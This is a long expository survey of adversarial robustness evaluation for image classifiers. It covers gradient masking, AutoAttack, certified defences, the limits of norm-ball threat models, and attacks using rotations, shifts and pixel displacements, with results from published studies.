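A failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. For example, Shaham and colleagues tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy on perturbed images at an L∞ radius of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an adversary who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can make any image uniformly grey, which would fool any classifier.

The search fails on some models because their gradients don't lead towards adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this, and an attack for each.

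- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. A defence that rounds pixel values before classifying them has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the defence as normal, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients. Since rounding barely changes the image, a function that returns its input unchanged often works.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that alter the input or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
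- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that pass the image through a network many times before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole loop.

They tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on such effects. Using perturbations within each defence's stated limits, their attacks reduced the accuracy of six of the seven to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. One of the other two, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, kept 47% accuracy.

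Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a failing search. One-step attacks might beat iterative ones, or attacks without access to the gradient might beat those that have it. Random sampling might find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. The success rate might not rise when the radius is made much larger, or might not reach 100% when the radius is unlimited. Poor attack settings can also cause these signs. On the cybersecurity classifiers, the one-step attack FGSM beat the iterative attack PGD because PGD's steps were too small.

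### Attack suites

The loss that the attacker maximises can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose the correct label's score is 200 higher than every other label's. The other probabilities are then at most e⁻²⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the usual 32-bit format, so the computer stores zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model like this. Dividing all its scores by the same constant changed none of its labels, but restored the gradients and lowered the measured robust accuracy.

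They propose a loss called the "difference of logits ratio", which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It is the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1), or −0.5, and it stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100.

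Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.

AutoAttack's four attacks are Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the new loss, an attack that looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

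AutoAttack is not always the strongest attack in practice. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy known from any attack, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. That paper automatically assembles new attack suites from AutoAttack's components. AutoAttack remains a standard measure, and both *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) rely on it.

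Researchers disagree about how much the suite adds to plain PGD. Doldo and colleagues report that PGD with a fixed step typically comes within one percentage point of RobustBench's result on ImageNet, and that Auto-PGD often does no better. Croce and Hein's averages suggest that the choice of loss matters more than the step size. Across 43 models, robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss averaged 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the new loss lowered the average to 48.5%. Plain PGD may therefore be nearly as good as the suite on models with useful gradients but badly overestimate the robustness of other models, and a tester can't identify those models in advance.

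*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives a scaling factor that keeps rounding errors small, and reports stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with cross-entropy, the margin loss or Croce and Hein's loss.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at radius 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Under attacks at radius 0.1, they had similar loss curves, with final average losses of 0.39 and 0.44, and similar robust accuracies of 73% and 75%. At radius 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8% and 68%. Durgule concludes that a smooth, slowly rising loss doesn't measure robustness, but the comparison mainly shows that results at one radius can be a poor guide to robustness at another.

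### Proof instead of search

Only a proof can establish that no allowed perturbation works. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches between on and off, so in principle a solver can examine each on-off pattern separately. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many of them without checking each one, but the computation still grows too quickly for large networks. Using an exact solver in adversarial training would be harder still, because the solver would face a new problem for every image on every pass through the data.

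Convex relaxation, a method that needs less computation, replaces the set of outputs that the perturbations can produce with a larger, simpler set. If even the larger set contains no incorrect output, the model is robust at that input. The simplest version tracks an interval for every unit. Each pixel starts with a lowest and a highest possible value, and each layer turns the intervals for its inputs into intervals for its outputs.

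The interval method can raise false alarms. Suppose two hidden units both equal the same input, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the final score is 0.1 plus the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0.1. The interval method treats the two units as if they could vary separately, so it allows any score from −0.1 to 0.3 and can't certify the input. Kolter and Wong (2017) use a tighter relaxation and train the network to make its worst-case bound small. Their method is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example within the norm ball, but it may also flag harmless inputs.

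Attacks give an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If an attack breaks 47 of 100 test images and a verifier certifies 30 of the others, robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 30% and 53%, and the status of the remaining 23 is unknown. The gap has been wide in practice. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. In 2025, Doldo and colleagues still described certification as computationally demanding for every prediction. They add that a certified model still needs testing with attacks, since the code that produces the proof may contain mistakes.

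## What does a norm ball allow, and what does it leave out?

Most of the attacks and proofs described so far use a norm ball as the set of allowed perturbations. Norm balls became standard mainly because they are convenient. A norm and a radius define the set, projection takes a few lines of code, and two groups that use the same norm and radius can compare their results directly. A small ball also saves labelling, because every image in it takes the original's label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the ball as a "label propagation" mechanism for this reason.

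The choice of norm was less well justified. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy picked L∞ because digital images can't record changes smaller than one brightness level. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "reasonable but arbitrary", since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change.

Goodfellow later defended L∞, arguing that it preserves labels better. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair under L1 was a 7 and a 9, with an L1 distance of 19.9 and an L2 distance of 3.21. Their L∞ distance was 0.996, almost the maximum. Shifting all 784 pixels up or down by 0.3 usually leaves a digit readable, but has an L1 size of 235 and an L2 size of 8.4. This noise is therefore a larger change than turning the 7 into the 9 under L1 and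 L2, but a smaller one under L∞. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

### How different the balls are

Each norm allows a different kind of change. Under an L0 limit, the adversary can give a few pixels any value, which is enough to draw a short stroke on a digit. An L1 limit allows either a few large changes or many tiny ones. An L2 limit restricts large changes to single values more heavily, because it squares each change. An L∞ limit lets every value change, but only by a small amount.

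The table gives common limits for MNIST, the CIFAR collections of small photographs, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. RobustBench has a track for each limit except the MNIST one, and Bunzel lists these tracks. The last two columns follow from the definitions of the norms.

| Images | Limit | Furthest one value can move | Largest L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ 0.3 | 76 brightness levels | 8.4 |
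| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | L∞ 8/255 | 8 levels | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 127 levels | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | L∞ 4/255 | 4 levels | 6.1 |

The two CIFAR-10 balls overlap, but neither contains the other. At a corner of the L∞ ball, all 3,072 values have moved by 8/255, so the L2 distance from the original is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, three and a half times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Even a random point in the L∞ ball is typically about 1.0 from the original in L2 distance. An adversary with an L2 limit of 0.5 can move only about 254 values by eight levels each, but it can move a single value by 127 levels, far outside the L∞ ball. Robustness in one ball therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in the other.

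Scores from different tracks aren't comparable either. In Bunzel's data, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 76.4% on the L2 track and 53.4% on the L∞ track. Bunzel considers the L2 limit a weaker threat. Image size matters too. The L∞ radius for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR-10, but the corners of the ImageNet ball are more than three times as far from the original image in L2 distance, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values to change.

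### Harmless changes outside the ball

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large perturbation under any of these norms. If the left half of a 32 × 32 image is black and the right half is white, a one-pixel shift switches a column of 32 pixels between black and white. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change by 1, giving an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of √96, or about 9.8. The usual L2 radius is about a twentieth of that L2 size.

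In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured how much a small rotation and shift changed two CIFAR-10 photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse. Both altered pictures were adversarial examples and still looked much like the originals. Yet at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed, and the distance from the original was at least 15.83 in L2 and at least 0.87 in L∞.

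A larger radius doesn't solve the problem, because any L∞ ball large enough to include these two pictures also includes a uniformly grey square.

### Different pictures inside the ball

Sharif and colleagues put the problem in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. The shifted photographs show that a small norm isn't necessary for two images to look alike. To test whether it is sufficient, they ran three online studies with 399 people in the United States. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten categories, and saw only one of three types of image:

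- unaltered images;
- images altered to fool a network but not people;
- images altered by a similar amount to fool both.

Different people saw the different versions, so if they disagreed about the contents, the versions couldn't be perceptually the same. The attacks targeted the adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues.

For the L0 study, a team member edited 75 digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible while checking the network's answer. For the other two studies, an algorithm altered 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. It used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, to keep one set of altered images as similar to the originals as possible and to make the other set less similar. Both sets stayed within the same norm limit. The table shows how often people chose the original label.

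| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. People were nearly as confident about the hand-edited digits as about the originals, and none of the 75 edited digits kept its original label in a majority vote. On the photographs, people's confidence dropped along with their accuracy.

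These results are weaker evidence about the usual CIFAR-10 limits, because the study used twelve times the usual L2 radius and about three times the usual L∞ radius. Sharif and colleagues found no published upper bound for imperceptible L2 changes, so they chose a radius of 6 by experiment. They accept that changes within smaller radii might not fool people, but note that smaller radii might also exclude real attacks.

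Replacing the norm with SSIM, which gives identical images a score of 1, creates similar problems. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face but only 0.87 against a noisy version of itself. One of the harmlessly rotated photographs scored 0.36 against its original, so any threshold low enough to allow that rotation also allows the change of face.

Combining two distance measures doesn't necessarily help. If an image must be within the limit on both, the set still leaves out every harmless change that either measure excludes, and if one is enough, the set still contains every label-changing image that either measure allows. Distances computed from a network's features are another option, but they have problems too.

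### Too sensitive or too invariant

If the ball around an image contains another image with a different true label, training a model to be robust throughout the ball trains it to misclassify that second image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this happens in practice. They call ordinary adversarial examples "sensitivity-based", because the model's prediction changes when it shouldn't. In an "invariance-based" example, the true label changes but the prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and overly robust models still classify it as a 3.

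Suppose the nearest real 5 is 20 pixels away from a certain 3, while another image, 60 pixels away, is plainly the same 3 with some specks in the background. If training covers fewer than 20 pixels, the model may still mislabel the speckled 3. If it covers 20 or more, a model that meets the training target has to call the 5 a "3". No radius rules out both errors, because the 5 is closer to the original image under this norm than the speckled 3 is.

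A distance that avoided this conflict would have to place every 3 closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest of ten labelled examples, one for each digit.

To make invariance-based examples, the researchers started with 100 MNIST test digits for each norm. For each digit, they found the closest image from another class, after trying small rotations and shifts that don't change a digit's label. For the L0 attack, they then grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and applied various combinations of clusters to the original, so that they could leave out changes that weren't needed to alter the label. The successful L0 examples changed 26 pixels on average. The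 L∞ versions used the full limit of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The L0 attack succeeded on 55% of its images. The automatic L∞ attack succeeded on 21% at radius 0.3 and 37% at radius 0.4, and hand editing raised these figures to 26% and 88%. For most of the MNIST images the researcher edited, the L∞ ball of radius 0.4 therefore contains an image that people read as a different digit.

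The next table covers the automatically generated images that people relabelled, and shows how often several models agreed with the new labels. All the models agreed with people on 99% of the unaltered digits. Binary-ABS is a defence that does not use adversarial training.

| Model | L0 images | L∞ images, 0.3 | L∞ images, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
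| Adversarially trained, L2 radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. The samples are small because people relabelled only some of each 100 images, but the gaps are large. Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy at radius 0.4 by the usual measure, which counts the original label as correct, but it agreed with people on only 8% of these images.

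A proof of robustness can be correct and still guarantee the original label for images in which people see a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 images made automatically at that radius, including those that failed to change the label people chose, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

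Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained models at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, and the models agreed with people less as the radius grew. Even models trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended model did. A model trained at 0.2 was also too invariant to changes of 0.3 and above, although ordinary robustness usually fades quickly outside the training radius.

Such models do so well on the test set partly because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the dataset may never contain the altered images that would expose the error. Some features also predict the label in this clean dataset without defining that label. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and it barely changes under L∞ noise.

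Tramèr and colleagues give a small mathematical example of this. The true label is the sign of x₁, which is always 1/2 or −1/2. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1. It almost always has the same sign as x₁ in the cleaned data but is largely unrelated to it elsewhere. Reversing the sign of x₁ takes a change of just over 0.5, while reversing the sign of x₂ takes more than 1. A model trained to resist changes of 0.99 can therefore succeed on the cleaned data by using x₂ and ignoring x₁, the feature that defines the label. Training on data in which x₂ varies at random would remove this option. The researchers tried a similar remedy on MNIST, adding small rotations and shifts during training. This improved agreement with people, but models trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended model.

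For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give examples rather than a full study. In one, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is hard to see. In another, taken from earlier work, an L∞ change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Both changes are larger than the usual benchmark radii.

### CIFAR-10 robustness in 2026

In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which uses an L∞ radius of 8/255, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 entry has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Later entries raised the record to 65.87% in 2020, 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, and the leaderboard lists no newer model. The top five entries were all trained with 50 million to 300 million synthetic images. A model with a proof of robustness ranks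 much lower, with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 44.73% on unaltered images.

Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model is higher because it measures accuracy against AutoAttack only. That model comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies the leading model after training. Before each activation function, MeanSparse inserts an operation that replaces values near a channel's average with the average, which blocks small variations. Like rounding, this operation hides the gradient. When attackers replaced it with a smooth substitute to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's accuracy.

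*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% at the same radius, without adversarial training. This result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard, because the model is randomised and was tested with a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws. The previous best for a randomised model under that test was 71.29%.

The leading model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know how far larger models and more data could raise robustness. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, they fitted the loss with the formula

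loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

The fit helped them use computation more efficiently. With the same training budget as an earlier record holder, a network less than a third the size scored about one point higher. But the fit also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model used. That estimate assumes no improvement in training methods and extrapolates from models that were all far below 90%.

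To find out why a limit might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The other 727, including a horse that no longer looked like one, counted as invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake.

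On these 2,629 images, the three people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have been right on every image the model got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

This is the best evidence here that label changes occur at the radius people actually use. It also limits what a benchmark score can mean, because a model that gave all 727 invalid images their original labels would be too invariant in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. The 90% figure is only a rough human ceiling, because all three raters belonged to the research team and the attack targeted the network, not them. The figure's closeness to the predicted plateau could be a coincidence.

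The leaderboard record has not improved since. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also finds diminishing returns from data. Across vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, robustness increased only logarithmically with the amount of data. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen collections were more robust than models trained on far larger ones. The comparison covers several kinds of attack, so it doesn't test the predicted 90% limit for CIFAR-10.

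### Do real attackers stay inside the ball?

Even a ball with no invalid images might have little to do with security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that people couldn't detect, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their audience doesn't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A standard example in the literature is a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

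Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network without limiting the size of the change. Altering only background pixels, at least three steps from any bright part of the digit, reduced its accuracy to 0% and left the digits readable. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also made the network misclassify digits, after a median of six tries.

An attacker may not need a perturbation at all. They can submit unaltered images until the model mislabels one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Adversarial training can make this easier. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network is less accurate on unaltered images than their normally trained one, so an attacker would need about 8 tries on average instead of 21.

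Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. He argued that a model's failure rate on ordinary data is only part of the question, because an attacker also cares whether errors are easy to find and repeat. FGSM perturbations fill no volume in the space of images, yet most undefended models fail on them. The right balance between ordinary and robust accuracy therefore depends on how often attackers are present. Based on Mądry and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, the robust network makes fewer errors overall than the standard one when PGD attacks make up more than about 16% of inputs.

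Defenders of norm balls can also reply that a model that fails on tiny changes can't be trusted on larger ones. This follows when the attacker's real options include everything in the ball, because adding options can't lower the maximum loss. Someone who can crop a video can usually also adjust its pixels slightly, so a failure inside the ball is a failure against that attacker too. But a model that withstands every change in the ball can still fail on changes outside it, as the line-drawing attack shows. The reply also assumes that no image in the ball has a different true label from the original.

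RobustBench gives reasons beyond security for its choice of norms. It cites evidence that robust models are useful for interpretability and for transfer learning, where a model trained on one task is the starting point for another, and that they sometimes resist kinds of perturbation they weren't trained on. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best defences trained models directly against the norm-bounded attack, and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of change.

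## Why can a small rotation fool a classifier?

Norm balls leave out small rotations and shifts, although these barely affect how a picture looks. We can build a perturbation set from them directly, using three numbers: an angle φ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. If the centre of the image is the point (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos φ − v sin φ + δu

v′ = u sin φ + v cos φ + δv

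A 30° rotation moves a pixel from (10, 0) to (8.7, 5), and a shift of three pixels to the right takes it to (11.7, 5). Few pixels land exactly on the grid, so bilinear interpolation sets each pixel of the new image to a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. Areas the original no longer covers usually become black.

The attacker still maximises the loss, but over these three numbers. If T(x; φ, δu, δv) is the transformed image, the problem is

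max over φ, δu, δv of loss(θ, T(x; φ, δu, δv), y)

A norm compares images position by position, so even a one-pixel shift is a large change under it, and a small rotation can move pixels further than that. Rotating an image by φ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(φ/2). A 5° rotation therefore moves the edge of an MNIST image by about 1.2 pixels and the edge of a 224-pixel photograph by nearly 10.

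In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) measured the L2 distances that rotations and shifts produce on MNIST. A 5° rotation averaged 3.7, more than the 3.21 between the 7 and the 9 that Goodfellow found. Sideways shifts of 5%, 10% and 20% averaged 5.2, 8.1 and 10.3. The distance grows more slowly for larger shifts because once a stroke no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further can't reduce that overlap.

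### Four searches

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 for their 299-pixel ImageNet photographs. They searched this set in four ways:

- one random transformation;
- the worst of ten random transformations;
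- projected gradient descent on the three numbers, with 200 steps from a random start;
- a grid of five values for each shift and 31 angles, or 775 combinations.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each search.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
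| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The grid search lowers accuracy the most on all three datasets, but the resulting accuracy is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The search tests angles 2° apart and, on the two smaller datasets, shifts 1.5 pixels apart, so it can miss a transformation between those values that fools the classifier.

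Rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts do, and combining the two reduces it much further. In the grid search on MNIST, accuracy fell to 90% with shifts alone, 71% with rotations alone, and 26% with both. The classifier therefore labels many digits correctly under every rotation alone and every shift alone on the grid, but mislabels them under some combination of the two.

The classifier is also much easier to fool on some images than on others. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified under a random transformation, only about 0.7% would be classified correctly in all ten of ten independent tries, but the actual figure was 20%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images have only a few transformations on the grid that fool the classifier, but that for a significant share of images, at least a fifth of the grid does. Ten random tries have about a 90% chance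 of fooling the classifier on such an image.

Networks misclassify the images even when no part of the object has left the frame. The researchers added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered images, but the grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Filling the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture, instead of black, didn't protect the CIFAR-10 network either.

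### Why the gradient search fails

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random guess. In norm balls, by contrast, gradient searches from different starting points reach similarly high losses.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and the shift along one axis for a few images. The plots showed many local peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fool a network fall into separate ranges. A network might mislabel a photograph at 8° and 20° but get it right at 14°, so a search that starts near 14° may climb a low peak and stop there.

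Having only three dimensions seems to make this worse. If a search in a norm ball on CIFAR-10 can't raise the loss by changing one pixel value, it has 3,071 others to try, while a search over rotations and shifts has only two other parameters. Interpolation also makes the slope with respect to a shift depend only on neighbouring pixels, so the slope describes the effect of moving the image by a fraction of a pixel but is of little use for predicting the effect of moving it by three.

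The small number of dimensions also makes the grid possible. Testing just two values for each number in a CIFAR-10 image would take 2³⁰⁷² attempts, compared with 775 for the whole grid of rotations and shifts.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, report the same problem in a vision system for landing aircraft. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. The attack rotates the image, as a rolling aircraft would, and succeeds if the estimate is wrong by more than 1,000 metres. On 100 test images, Auto-PGD did no better than random sampling. When the attack could also change the contrast, Auto-PGD did worse than random sampling.

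A global search worked better. It divides the range of angles and contrasts into boxes, tests a point in each, and keeps splitting the boxes that could still contain the largest error. With rotations of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, the search raised the median error above 1,000 metres within two seconds, while Auto-PGD levelled off at around 500. In theory, the search eventually finds the worst case if the error varies smoothly enough. A jump in the output, such as when the network switches to a different candidate runway, breaks that condition.

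### Networks trained on a norm ball

Adversarial training on an L∞ ball gave little protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it made the network more vulnerable. Engstrom and colleagues' L∞-trained MNIST network kept 1.2% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. Shifts account for most of the difference. With shifts alone, the L∞-trained network kept 34% accuracy and the standard one 90%, while with rotations alone both kept about 71%. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training raised accuracy under the full grid slightly, from 2.8% to 6.0%.

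The researchers also applied L∞ perturbations to rotated and shifted images. The drops in accuracy roughly added up. For example, if one kind of change lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other by 30, the two together lower it by about 50.

### Training and voting

The obvious remedy is data augmentation, here rotating and shifting each training image at random. This solved most of the problem on MNIST and helped a lot on CIFAR-10, but it did little for ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%.

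Training on random transformations teaches a network to do well on average, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tried a rough version of adversarial training, in which they drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as standard training and kept accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs at 76.1%.

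Their other remedy needs no retraining. The network labels several randomly transformed copies of the input, rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The table shows accuracy under the grid search.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
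| Worst-of-ten training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-ten training over a wider range, with voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% |

Voting works only if the network classifies most of the copies correctly. Adding voting to the standard MNIST network lowered its accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 18.8%. On CIFAR-10, voting lowered the standard network's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

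Some of the robustness from augmentation depends on how the empty areas are filled. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black borders kept 60% accuracy against a grid search with black borders, but only 41% when mirrored pixels filled the gaps.

### Shifts and rotations in newer networks

For shifts, part of the cause is the network's design. Many networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, for example by keeping every second value. If a row of values is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, this keeps 0, 0, 0, but after a shift of one pixel it keeps 1, 1, 1. Signal engineers call this aliasing, and the usual way to prevent it is to smooth out fine detail before discarding values.

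*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applied this fix to a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches, and replaced the parts that depend on a patch's absolute position. It then looked for the worst shift of up to six pixels. The original small model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the redesigned model's fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. The accuracy of an even smaller original model fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. An earlier design, which guarantees the same output for whole-pixel shifts, lost no accuracy on those, but its accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 78.2% when the attacker could also use half-pixel shifts.

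These were cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a real camera moves, a new strip of the scene comes into view instead. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested both kinds of shift on a network designed to ignore cyclic shifts, using it to retrieve the stored image most similar to a given image. A cyclic shift of one pixel didn't change the match, but a realistic shift of one pixel could produce a completely different match.

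Removing sensitivity to shifts doesn't remove sensitivity to rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a change that makes networks more stable under shifts, but all the tested versions lost accuracy steadily as images were rotated further, from 0° to 20°. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a similar contrast for DINOv2, a widely used vision model. When researchers used its features to outline objects, the overlap with the correct outlines was 0.762 on upright images, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a 90° rotation.

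Rotations of up to 30° look much less harmful when measured by how much they change a model's features. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) finds that the features of several current vision models, including DINOv2, stay similar over that range. But multimodal chat models that use such features often failed to recognise one image as a rotated copy of another. Even if features stay similar on average, a particular angle could still change the label of a particular image.

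### Moving each pixel separately

A rotation moves all the pixels according to one rule. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) instead lets each pixel have its own horizontal and vertical displacement, so the attacker chooses 2,048 numbers for a 32 × 32 image. This can stretch the picture slightly and unevenly, for example by bending the stroke of a digit.

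To keep the distortion smooth, they penalise differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

minimise attack loss + τ × (sum of differences between neighbours)

The attack loss is low when the network outputs the attacker's target label, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't define a fixed perturbation set, since moving every pixel by the same amount adds nothing to it, however far the pixels move. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) instead defines a set by capping the length of every displacement. The cap alone doesn't make the distortion smooth, though, because neighbouring pixels can still move in opposite directions.

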